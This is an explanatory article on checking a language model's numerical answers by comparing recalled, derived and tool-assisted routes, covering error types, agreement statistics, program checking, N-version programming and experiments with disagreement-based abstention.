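# Catching quantitative errors by asking models the same question through different routes

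## Recall, derivation and tools as three ways to the same number

People often ask large language models for numbers, such as a drug dose, a company's debt or the population of a district. A user who does not already know the answer has little way to tell a wrong number from a right one. One check is to have the model find the same quantity by another route and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding or a known approximation can explain, at least one of them is wrong. If they match, there is more reason to trust them, but how much more is harder to say, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

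A route is one way of getting an answer from a model. A recalled answer is a number the model states at once, from what it learned in training. A derived answer is one it works out from other quantities in written steps. A tool-assisted answer relies on the output of something outside the model, such as a calculator, a program the model writes and runs, or a web search. When two routes give different numbers, we call the difference a flag, because it warns that the first answer may be wrong.

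Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a user can send the same prompt ten times and see whether the answers vary. A user can also reword the question. Both checks are easier than asking through a different route and can expose a number that was close to a guess, but neither requires the model to draw on different knowledge. If training fixed a wrong figure firmly, ten samples and ten paraphrases may all return it. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, make the same distinction between their method and earlier ones that sample or paraphrase. They compared a model's direct answer with the answer it reached through a fixed list of sub-questions. In one version, they sent each sub-question in a separate call that did not include the original question. They checked every list by hand, so a mismatch could not come from a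 badly chosen set of sub-questions.

The routes overlap more than their definitions suggest. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, but some of that reasoning derives nothing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that frontier models could access 10–20% of facts only when they reasoned first, and concluded that the reasoning mainly helped them reach knowledge they had already stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that replacing meaningful reasoning with dummy computation kept some of the benefit, but never all of it. A model may therefore have recalled a number even if it wrote several lines of text first. A derived answer has to depend on its intermediate quantities, so changing the inputs should change the result.

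### The mass of the atmosphere

The mass of Earth's atmosphere is a convenient test case because a model can recall it, derive it or use tools to find it. The recalled value is about 5.1 × 10^18 kg, a figure common in reference works.

The derivation starts from the fact that air pressure at the ground is the weight of the air above each square metre. Pressure times Earth's surface area gives the total weight, and dividing by g, the acceleration due to gravity, turns weight into mass:

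m = P × A / g = 101,325 × (5.1 × 10^14) / 9.81 ≈ 5.3 × 10^18 kg

The pressure is in pascals (newtons per square metre), the area in square metres and g in metres per second squared. The meteorologist Jeff Haby poses this calculation to his readers as a riddle.

The third route is a search, which can find a published value. *The Mass of the Atmosphere* (Trenberth and Smith, 2005) gives 5.1480 × 10^18 kg, calculated from global weather records.

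The derived figure is 2.3% above the published one because the derivation used the pressure at sea level, 1,013.25 hectopascals (a hectopascal is 100 pascals). This treats the space filled by land above sea level as if it were air. Trenberth and Smith put the average pressure at the actual surface at 985.50 hectopascals. With that figure, the simple formula gives 5.12 × 10^18 kg, within about half a per cent of theirs. Most of the remaining difference comes from small corrections for Earth's shape and for the weakening of gravity with height. A correct but simplified derivation should be off by a few per cent, so the gap isn't evidence of a mistake.

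Suppose the model takes a pressure of 1,013 from a weather report and treats it as pascals when the unit is hectopascals. Even if every later step is correct, the result will be 5.3 × 10^16 kg, which is 100 times too small. A reader who doesn't know the rough mass of an atmosphere wouldn't notice the error. Comparing the result with a recalled value of 5.1 × 10^18 kg exposes the discrepancy, and a search would settle which of the two to keep.

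Looking a number up can also introduce errors. A table of Earth data from the textbook publisher Macmillan lists the mass of the atmosphere as 5.1 × 10^21, in grams; a model that copies the number but labels it "kg" will be wrong by a factor of 1,000. *Mass of the Atmosphere* (Liu, 1999), to which Andrea Gillespie also contributed, collects nine values from encyclopaedias and textbooks. Seven lie between 4.99 and 5.3 × 10^18 kg, but one textbook gives 5 × 10^19, which is ten times too high. If that textbook was in a model's training data and also comes up in its search results, recall and lookup can agree on the wrong value because both rely on the same source.

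A misread question does more damage. Suppose a user asks for the mass of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and the model thinks the user means the whole atmosphere. UCAR, a consortium of American universities that studies the atmosphere, puts about 75–80% of the total mass in the troposphere, so the right answer is roughly 3.9 to 4.1 × 10^18 kg. The model recalls 5.1 × 10^18 kg, derives 5.3 × 10^18 and looks up 5.15 × 10^18. These answers agree to within a few per cent, but all are a quarter to a third too high. Comparing them can't reveal the mistake because the model misread the question before trying any of the three routes. Rewording the question has a better chance of exposing this error, though it is weak against others, because "the mass of the air below the tropopause", the troposphere's upper boundary, is harder to misread in the same way.

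### Five kinds of numerical error

It helps to sort errors by where they enter, since that largely decides which second route can expose them.

| Kind of error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Recalling the faulty textbook value | 5 × 10^19 kg |
| Wrong formula | Forgetting to divide by g | 5.2 × 10^19 "kg" |
| Wrong arithmetic | Losing a power of ten in the multiplication | 5.3 × 10^17 kg |
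| Wrong unit | Reading hectopascals as pascals | 5.3 × 10^16 kg |
| Wrong scope | Giving the whole atmosphere for the troposphere | 5.1 × 10^18 kg |

The first two rows show how two unrelated mistakes can produce nearly the same wrong answer. A model that recalls the bad textbook figure and then leaves g out of its derivation gets two answers about 3% apart, both ten times too large. Such coincidences should be rare when answers can fall anywhere across many powers of ten. Errors with a shared cause are a greater worry. The same-error rate counts both kinds, since it is the chance that the second route gives the same wrong answer as the first, given that the first is wrong.

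A calculator helps most with arithmetic. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) separates two abilities that the word "numeracy" covers. One is reading a numeral as the right quantity, so that 0.5, 1/2 and 50% all count as the same value. The other is carrying out a procedure correctly. Code handles the second but leaves much of the first to the model, which still has to decide what to enter. A program that multiplies 1,013 by Earth's area and divides by 9.81 will return a precise but wrong answer. Running the model's own derivation through a calculator therefore checks only the arithmetic, because the formula and inputs stay the same, while searching for the finished value brings in outside information.

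Errors do not always fit into one category. Smink (2026), in *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning*, describes a model that had to calculate the return on an investment that grew from 100 to 214. It divided 214 by 100, wrote 1.214 instead of 2.14, subtracted one and reported 21.4%. The correct answer is 114%. Smink classifies this as both a wrong formula and wrong arithmetic, although the model wrote a correct formula, end value divided by starting value, minus one.

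Smink deals mainly with wrong scope, where a number is correct but belongs to another year, population, unit or definition. Plain unit slips have their own row above because a change of route exposes them so readily. In one example, a model gave a company's balance at the end of 2014 as $1,701 million, which was the figure for the end of 2013. The correct figure, $1,171 million, was in the same table. In another, a claim that 50% of households would see lower water bills became a claim that bills would fall by 50%.

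A human annotator read 79 pieces of reasoning by a small model (7 billion parameters) and found scope errors in 44.7% of the 38 that checked a factual claim and 26.8% of the 41 that answered a financial question. The errors contributed to a wrong final answer 35.3% of the time in fact-checking and 81.8% of the time in the financial questions. These small samples show that the problem is common in such a model, but they are weak evidence of the rate in a leading one. Smink also sorts the numbers in a model's reasoning into those taken from the supplied documents, derived from other numbers, or recalled from memory, and scope errors appeared in all three groups.

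Whether a second route catches a scope error depends on where the confusion lies. It can catch the mistake over the 2014 balance, because adding the year's changes to the opening balance would give $1,171 million. It does not catch a misread question, which is an old and persistent failing. *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sorts 304,865 wrong solutions from 15 models into 39 types of error. Misunderstanding what the problem required made up 11.93% of the errors of GPT-3.5-turbo and 4.83% of those of o1-mini, a later OpenAI model built to reason at length. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison shows that the share fell as models improved, though not to zero.

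### When two numbers count as the same

The simplest rule for flagging disagreement between answers is exact match, which suits counts and dates but works badly for measurements. It would flag two careful published values for the mass of the atmosphere, Trenberth and Smith's 5.1480 × 10^18 kg and the 1994 estimate it replaced, 5.1441 × 10^18 kg. Rounding can also make answers differ. Smink uses exact match to score answers to FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, and one of those questions has a listed answer of 10%, although dividing 10 by 99 gives 10.1%.

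A percentage tolerance accepts two numbers if they differ by less than, say, 5%. That accepts the sea-level derivation and rejects the hectopascal slip. A 1% tolerance would flag a good derivation, and a 10% tolerance would accept another of the nine values on Liu's page, where a source's 5 × 10^15 tons appears as 5.5 × 10^18 kg. If the source meant metric tons, the correct conversion is 5.0 × 10^18 kg, and 5.5 × 10^15 is the same mass in American short tons.

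Percentages also treat large errors lopsidedly. An answer 100 times too small is off by 99%, while one 100 times too large is off by 9,900%. Logarithmic distance removes the asymmetry:

e = log10(estimate) − log10(true value)

The unit of e is the order of magnitude, a factor of ten. The sea-level derivation scores +0.01 and the hectopascal slip −1.99; a slip of the same size in the other direction would score about +2. The same measure can compare two routes if the second route's answer replaces the true value and the sign is ignored. It works only for positive quantities, so it can't be used for a profit that might be a loss.

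Logarithmic error is the natural choice for rough estimation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) uses it on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for an estimate built from a few known facts. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, came within half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three) on 13.8% of its answers and within one order on 25.6%. More than half of its answers were off by a factor of more than 100. A wide tolerance is enough to catch errors this large, but it would miss the troposphere mistake, because an answer that is a quarter to a third too high is off by only 0.10 to 0.12 orders of magnitude.

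Some researchers use another language model to compare answers. The judge model in Madhwal and colleagues' experiments followed a written rubric that standardized units and abbreviations, allowed a numerical tolerance and required dates to match exactly.

### Measuring how well flags work

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 50 wrong, and a second route flags some of the answers. The counts below are invented for illustration.

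| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 135 | 155 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that are flagged, which is 30 of 50, or 60%. Many papers call this "recall", but here that word refers to memory. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, which is 30 of 45, or 67%. Some papers combine the two into their harmonic mean, called F1, which is 0.63. The other 15 flags are false alarms, and they fall on 10% of the correct answers. Of the 155 unflagged answers, 20 are still wrong, or about 13%, compared with 25% of all answers before the check.

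These counts of false alarms and detections depend on which answer is being tested. If a model correctly recalls 5.1 × 10^18 kg but the hectopascal slip makes its derived answer wrong, the disagreement is a false alarm when the recalled answer is being tested and a detection when the derived answer is. Madhwal and colleagues always test the direct answer.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In the table, the detector flags only the wrong answer in 54% of such pairs and flags both or neither in 42%, so the AUROC is 0.54 + 0.42/2 = 0.75. If a detector gives a graded score, such as the logarithmic distance between the routes' answers, AUROC measures the whole ranking without a fixed tolerance.

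Precision depends heavily on how often the model errs. If the model got only 10 of the 200 questions wrong, the same detector would catch 6 errors and raise 19 false alarms. Precision would drop to 24%, but the AUROC would still be 0.75. Madhwal and colleagues report both kinds of measure because error rates on one of their question sets ranged from about 10% to about 90%, depending on the model.

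All of these measures also depend on the answer key being right. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports an audit of the 29 questions, out of 529, on which the models roughly agreed with each other but differed from the key by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude. Only four had a value that could be checked independently, and in all four the models were right and the key was wrong. Most of the others were badly posed.

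## What probability theory says about agreement and disagreement

Three rates determine how well a two-route check works: the first route's error rate, e; the same-error rate, s; and the false-alarm rate, f, which is the chance that the second route gives a different answer when the first is right. In the invented table of 200 questions above, e is 0.25, s is 0.40 and f is 0.10.

Every question falls into one of four cells, and multiplying the rates gives the share in each:

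| | First answer wrong | First answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Routes differ (flag) | e(1 − s) | (1 − e)f |
| Routes agree | es | (1 − e)(1 − f) |

The useful measures are ratios of these cells:

detection rate = 1 − s

precision = e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)f]

chance of error after agreement = es / [es + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, and the second route disagrees with 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and the second route agrees with 855 of the 900 right ones. If it also repeats 2% of the errors (s = 0.02), 2 of the 857 agreements are wrong, so the chance that an agreed answer is wrong is about 0.2%, down from 10% with one route. If it repeats 60% of the errors (s = 0.6), 60 of the 915 agreements are wrong, and the chance of error falls by only about a third, to 6.6%.

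The worse of these two checks produces more agreement, 91.5% against 85.7%, so it would look better to a user who doesn't know the right answers. Measuring s takes many questions with known answers, because only the wrong answers count. A model with a 1% error rate makes about 10 errors in 1,000 questions. If the second route repeats 3 of the 10, the 95% confidence interval for s runs from about 7% to 65%.

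The odds of error are the chance that an answer is wrong divided by the chance that it is right. Agreement multiplies these odds by s/(1 − f), and a flag multiplies them by (1 − s)/f. In the example, agreement divides the odds by about 48 when s is 0.02, but by only 1.6 when s is 0.6. If s equals 1 − f, the second route agrees with wrong answers as often as with right ones, so both factors are 1 and the comparison gives no information about whether the answer is right.

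If the two routes' errors were independent, s would be very small for most numerical questions, because the second route would have to make a mistake and happen to reach the same wrong number. With a 10% error rate and 20 equally likely wrong values, s would be 0.10/20, or 0.005. On a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, s would be 0.10. Numerical questions therefore have an advantage over yes-or-no questions, but a shared cause of error can eliminate it.

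### False alarms from a weak second route

The more accurate the first route is, the less likely a flag is to mark a real error. If e = 0.01, s = 0.3 and f = 0.05, then out of 10,000 answers, 100 are wrong and the check flags 70 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 right answers, which is 495. Only 70 of the 565 flags, about one in eight, mark a real error. If each flag takes ten minutes to look into, the user spends about 80 minutes for every error found. Switching to the second answer whenever the routes differ would be worse, since it would discard 495 right answers to correct at most 70 wrong ones.

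Most false alarms come from the second route's mistakes. When the first answer is right, the second differs only if it is wrong or the tolerance is too tight. A weak second route therefore has a high false-alarm rate, f. If f rises to 30% in the example, there are 2,970 false alarms, and only about one flag in 43 marks a real error. For half the flags to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.7%, which is below the first route's error rate.

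Agreement with a weak route can still be strong evidence, as long as the route rarely makes the same mistake as the first. Suppose a rough derivation disagrees with half of the right recalled answers (f = 0.5) but agrees with only 2% of the wrong ones (s = 0.02). If 10% of recalled answers are wrong (e = 0.10), the chance of error after agreement is 0.4%, not much higher than with the accurate second route. But the routes agree on only 45% of questions, and 450 of the 548 flags per 1,000 questions are false alarms, so the rough derivation is poor for finding errors.

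### What averaging removes from an estimate

Two rough estimates seldom match exactly, so people often average several instead. Whether that helps depends on which part of the error changes from one answer to the next. The earlier formula for logarithmic error used the letter e, which now stands for the error rate, so call the logarithmic error d. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* splits the error of a model's kth answer to question j into three parts:

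d_jk = μ + c_j + u_jk

The overall bias, μ, is the model's average error across all questions. The item-level error, c_j, is the further error that every answer to question j shares. The random remainder, u_jk, varies between answers to the same question. If a model overestimates by 0.1 orders of magnitude on average, its answers to one question have an average error of +0.6, and one of those answers has an error of +0.4, then μ is 0.1, c_j is 0.5 and u_jk is −0.2.

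Averaging the logarithms of N answers leaves an error of μ + c_j plus the average of the N remainders. The remainders tend to cancel because some are positive and some negative, but μ and c_j are the same in every answer, so averaging doesn't reduce them. Taking the median doesn't help either, because if every answer is ten times too high, the median is too.

Let A be the variance of c_j across questions and B the average variance of the remainders within a question. If the remainders are independent of one another, the expected squared error of the average is

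μ² + A + B/N

Only the last term shrinks as N grows. Suppose μ is 0.1 and A and B are both 0.25. A single answer then has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.71 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 5.2. Averaging 30 answers reduces the factor to 3.3, and averaging more cannot reduce it below 3.2.

The effective number of answers expresses the same limit in another way. Let ρ = A/(A + B), the share of the variance that comes from item-level error. Leaving the overall bias aside, the variance of an average of N answers is

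A + B/N = (A + B) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

If the answers shared no item-level error, an average of n of them would have variance (A + B)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number of answers = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* credits this result to Kish (1965). With ρ at 0.1, 30 answers are equivalent to 7.7 independent ones, and with ρ at 0.5 they are equivalent to 1.9. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large N is. The median ρ for 15 small open models was 0.906, at which 30 answers are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones.

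Yes-or-no questions have a similar limit. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, give each model a hidden score on each question and count an error when the score falls below a threshold. The score combines a factor common to all the models, such as the difficulty of the question, with noise of the model's own. If every model has error rate ε and any two hidden scores have correlation r, the best possible way of combining infinitely many models still has an error rate of

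Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √r)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about 12%. It falls towards zero only as the correlation does.

A second route has its own bias and item-level errors, so it may add information that more answers from the first route can't. Comparing the two answers can reveal only the error the routes don't share, because the shared error cancels when one answer is subtracted from the other. Suppose each route's item-level error is typically 0.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3.2, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.9. The typical difference between them is √(2 × 0.25 × 0.1), or about 0.22 orders of magnitude. The two estimates would then typically differ by a factor of about 1.7, and the user might well accept both.

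### Independence by design

For some calculations, a user can choose related questions so that a program's mistake on the original question does not make mistakes on the related ones more likely. This idea comes from research on program checking, a field that *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) helped found. *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) restates Blum's definition, in which a program checker takes a program, one input and a number k that sets the confidence. If the program is right on every input, the checker must report "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k. If the program is wrong on the given input, the checker must report a bug with at least that probability. With k = 10, it misses a wrong answer less than once in a thousand times. If the program is right on the given input but wrong on others, the definition allows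 either report.

The obvious way to check a program is to run a second program for the same problem and compare the results. Kompella and Adleman rule this out by requiring a useful checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem, not counting its calls to the program under test. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) adds that if the first program contains a common mistake, the second is likely to contain it too. It also explains a method by Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld that runs the same program on different inputs.

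Suppose a program finds the remainder when a number from 0 to 111 is divided by 7, but always returns 3 for 100, when the right answer is 2. Running it on 100 again won't reveal the error. The user can instead pick a random number from 0 to 111, say 45, and ask for the remainders of 45 and 100 − 45 = 55. These are 3 and 6, which add up to 9, and subtracting 7 gives the right answer, 2. If the random number is 110, the other number is −10, which is out of range, so the user adds 112 to get 102. This doesn't change the remainder, because 112 is a multiple of 7. The remainders of 110 and 102 are 5 and 4, which also add up to 9 and give 2.

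The two substitutes depend on each other, but each on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 111. Even if the program gets 100 wrong, it is no more likely to be wrong on either substitute than on a random input. If the program is wrong on at most a fifth of all inputs, the chance that it gets at least one of the two wrong is at most two fifths, so each random split gives the right answer with a probability of at least three fifths. The user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common result, a method Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld call self-correction.

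Multiplication works similarly. The user randomly splits each number into two parts, asks the program for the four products of those parts and adds them up, with a small correction when a split wraps around the end of the range. If the program gets at most one product in 16 wrong, all four are right at least 75% of the time. Warmbrand's procedure repeats this 12 × ln(1/β) times to keep the chance of a wrong final answer below β. For a chance of one in a thousand, it needs 83 repetitions.

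All this assumes that the program is right on most random inputs, which a user has to test first. It isn't enough to pick random pairs of numbers and check that their remainders add up to the remainder of their sum. A program that always returns zero passes that test, because 0 + 0 = 0, and so does one that doubles every number before dividing. Warmbrand's tester therefore also requires that raising the input by 1 raises the remainder by 1, with 6 going back to 0, and both faulty programs fail this second test. Similarly, a language model that reads every pressure as 100 times too small would pass any test that only adds pressures together. To catch that error, the user has to compare the model's answer with a pressure they already know.

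Testing a language model on random inputs can also misrepresent its accuracy. A model may correctly multiply the round numbers that people usually ask about but fail on most random pairs of the same length. Splitting an easy product into random parts would then turn a right answer into a wrong one.

The method also needs an equation that links the answer to answers for random inputs. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) reports that for over 40 years experts had to derive such equations by hand. It describes a system in which language model agents suggest related inputs and other software searches for an equation that fits. The system found equations for 64 of 80 mathematical and machine-learning functions. Recalled facts aren't linked by equations like these. A district's population can't be calculated from the populations of two random districts, so the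 method can provide independent checks of arithmetic but not of the facts that go into it.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers had meanwhile tried to get independence through N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs to one specification and the system compares their outputs or takes a majority vote. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish railways used the same idea around Gothenburg, where a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

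Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why writing programs separately does not make them fail independently. Imagine everyone who might write a program to the specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on input x. Two programs drawn at random from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². If p is the average of θ over all inputs, then

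chance that both fail = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the joint failure probability would be p², with no variance term. The actual probability equals p² only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally hard. In Eckhardt and Lee's example, two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely and both coins are always under the same one, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.26, not 0.25, even though neither coin affects the other.

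The difference is far larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. If one program fails, the chance that a second also fails is p + (variance of θ)/p, which is the formula divided by p. Eckhardt and Lee made up a population in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures, at most a tenth of programs fail on any one input, and the average failure rate is 0.02%. In that population, the chance that a second program also fails is about 3%, roughly 145 times what it would be if failures were independent. A majority vote among five such programs cuts the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five orders of magnitude under independence. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five under independence.

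Voting can make errors more likely. If 60% of programs fail on certain hard inputs and none fail on the rest, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the hard inputs and has no effect on the others. Similarly, if a language model gives the same wrong number 60% of the time, taking more samples makes that number more likely to be selected as the most common answer.

Eckhardt and Lee draw both programs from one population, which resembles sampling the same route twice. Recall and web search are more like two populations, each with its own hard questions. The probability that both routes are wrong is then p₁p₂ plus the covariance of the two difficulties, where p₁ and p₂ are the routes' error rates. The covariance is zero if the questions that are hard for one route are no harder than average for the other, and unlike a variance it can be negative. But changing routes doesn't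 always help. Suppose one route is wrong 10% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. A second route is never wrong on the first half and wrong 40% of the time on the other. Each has an error rate of 20%. Two separate answers from the first route are both wrong 5% of the time, but if one answer comes from each route, both are wrong 6% of the time.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real programs. Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test a year later, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, had instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test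 cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 126 cases in which two or more programs failed. There were 1,255, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

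In Knight and Leveson's counts, the same-error rate also depends on which route comes first. A program from Irvine failed on 97 inputs, and one from Virginia failed on 94 of those, or 97%. The Virginia program failed on 2,297 inputs in all, so the Irvine program shared only 4% of its failures. These figures are upper limits on s, because two programs can fail on the same input with different outputs, which a comparison would expose.

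About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. In one, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot that the angle they form can be 180 degrees as well as 0. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first failed in all 37 cases where the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Their programs failed between 71 and 206 times each, but this fault made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times. The same misconception can therefore produce errors on different inputs, where comparing the programs' answers will catch them.

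Knight and Leveson tested a single problem with short programs, the longest about 1,000 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it doesn't work. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require. The cost of writing several programs also limited the method's use. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026)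 reports that people have started to experiment again with many implementations of one specification.

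## Experiments comparing direct answers with answers built step by step

The usual way to check a language model against itself is to send it the same prompt many times. In self-consistency, the best-known version, a model writes several lines of reasoning and the user keeps the most common final answer. SelfCheckGPT compares a response with other samples and treats contradictions as signs that the model made something up. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures their spread across the groups, so it is zero when every sample means the same thing. All three methods assume that a model will guess differently each time if it doesn't know the answer.

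Ding (2026) tested that assumption on 265,000 samples in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. In a graduate course, 53 students drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model family from 2025. One test was GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the full-size model's samples agreed, and the majority answer in those cases was wrong 48% of the time. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, but the model was slightly more accurate.

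Agreement predicted correctness better on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on GPQA. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, which is moderate at best, and 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. This fits the earlier point that wrong answers coincide less often when more of them are possible.

### Direct and decomposed answers to factual questions

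Madhwal and colleagues instead varied the route to the answer. They gave nine models 1,433 questions from six public datasets, and each question takes several facts to answer. The models could not search the web, and they ranged from open ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest available in 2025.

Each model answered the question directly and in two other ways that used the fixed list of sub-questions. In the assistive regime, it received the whole list with the question and answered everything in one response. In the incremental regime, it answered the sub-questions in separate calls, and a final call combined the results.

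One question asked how many more career home runs the player with the highest slugging percentage in 1954 hit than the first African American in Major League Baseball. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 142 when asked directly. With the sub-questions, it named Willie Mays, with 660 home runs, and Jackie Robinson, with 141, and subtracted to get 519, which matches the answer key.

Madhwal and colleagues propose disagreement-based abstention, which replaces the direct answer with "I don't know" whenever the two final answers differ. They compared it with asking the model "are you sure?" and abstaining if it answers no. The table shows results for two of the six datasets, with the assistive regime as the second route. Each pair of figures gives F1, then AUROC. The F1 for flagging every answer is calculated from the models' error rates; the AUROC of that policy is always 0.5.

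| Model and dataset | Direct answers wrong | Flag every answer (F1) | "Are you sure?" | Disagreement | Either check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Bamboogle | 15% | 0.27 | 0.47 / 0.66 | 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.67 / 0.79 |
| GPT-5.1, CRAG | 35% | 0.52 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Bamboogle | 54% | 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.63 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, CRAG | 58% | 0.74 | 0.53 / 0.64 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.70 |
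| Qwen3-8B, Bamboogle | 88% | 0.94 | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 0.94 / 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B, CRAG | 80% | 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.68 | 0.89 / 0.73 | 0.91 / 0.67 |

Across these three models and all six datasets, disagreement had a higher F1 than "are you sure?" in 17 of 18 comparisons. With the assistive regime, it also had a higher AUROC in 16. But F1 overstates how well disagreement works when a model is usually wrong. For Qwen3-8B on Bamboogle, disagreement had an F1 of 0.93, which a user could match by rejecting every answer. Its AUROC of 0.82 is better evidence that it can tell wrong answers from right ones.

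The clearest success is Llama-3.3-70B on Bamboogle, which had 123 questions after filtering. The model got 67 of them wrong. Asking it "Are you sure?" caught 37% of those errors. Checking whether its direct and step-by-step answers disagreed caught 90%, with four or five false alarms among the 56 right answers. When the two answers agreed, about one in eight was wrong, compared with more than half of all answers.

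Part of this success came from supplying the sub-questions in the second route, which raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on Bamboogle from 46% to 72%. A user who had a reliable list of sub-questions would do better to take the second answer than to use it only as a check on the first. The sub-questions raised GPT-5.1's accuracy by just three percentage points, so its results are better evidence about disagreement between two routes of similar accuracy.

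### Errors that survive the change of route

CRAG was the only dataset on which GPT-5.1 did better with "are you sure?". The model got 57 of the 163 questions wrong, and disagreement caught only about 23 of those errors. In the other 34 or so, the assistive answer matched the wrong direct answer. One would expect this if the model had learned a wrong fact, because it would make the same mistake when answering a sub-question about that fact.

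Asking "are you sure?" can catch some of these errors because a model may repeat an answer but not confirm it. If the user abstains when an answer fails either check, an error goes undetected only if the model gives it on both routes and then confirms it. On CRAG, combining the checks raised GPT-5.1's F1 to 0.75, from 0.66 for the better single check.

The combination also produces the false alarms of both checks. Compared with disagreement alone, it raised AUROC on five of the six datasets for GPT-5.1 but lowered AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B. Those two models made fewer errors that persisted when the route changed, so the extra check had fewer errors to catch.

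### Changing the route or sampling again

Madhwal and colleagues also compared disagreement with resampling. They drew seven direct answers to each question and abstained unless at least four had the same meaning. For Llama-3.3-70B on Bamboogle, this caught only 2% of the errors, because the model gave the same answer at least four times for nearly every question it got wrong. They suggest that disagreement works because knowledge is stable while invented answers vary at random, but these errors were also fairly stable across samples and changed when the model had to go through the intermediate facts.

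Four out of seven is a lenient standard for agreement, so this test made resampling look worse than it is. In a second comparison, Madhwal and colleagues counted how many of the seven samples supported the most common answer and chose the cutoff that gave the best F1. The best cutoff was always six or seven. Averaged over three datasets, the results were much closer:

| Model | Detection rate, resampling | Detection rate, disagreement | AUROC, resampling | AUROC, disagreement |
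|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 91% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 89% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55% | 88% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 55% | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Changing the route was far better than resampling for only one of the four models, Llama-3.3-70B. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the comparison, resampling did slightly better on both measures. The two methods also used similar numbers of tokens (the pieces of text that models process). Disagreement with the assistive regime used 5.6 times as many as a direct answer, and resampling used 6.5 times as many. Asking "Are you sure?" used only 1.3 times as many, so adding it to either method would take few extra tokens.

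### What the reliability multiplier leaves out

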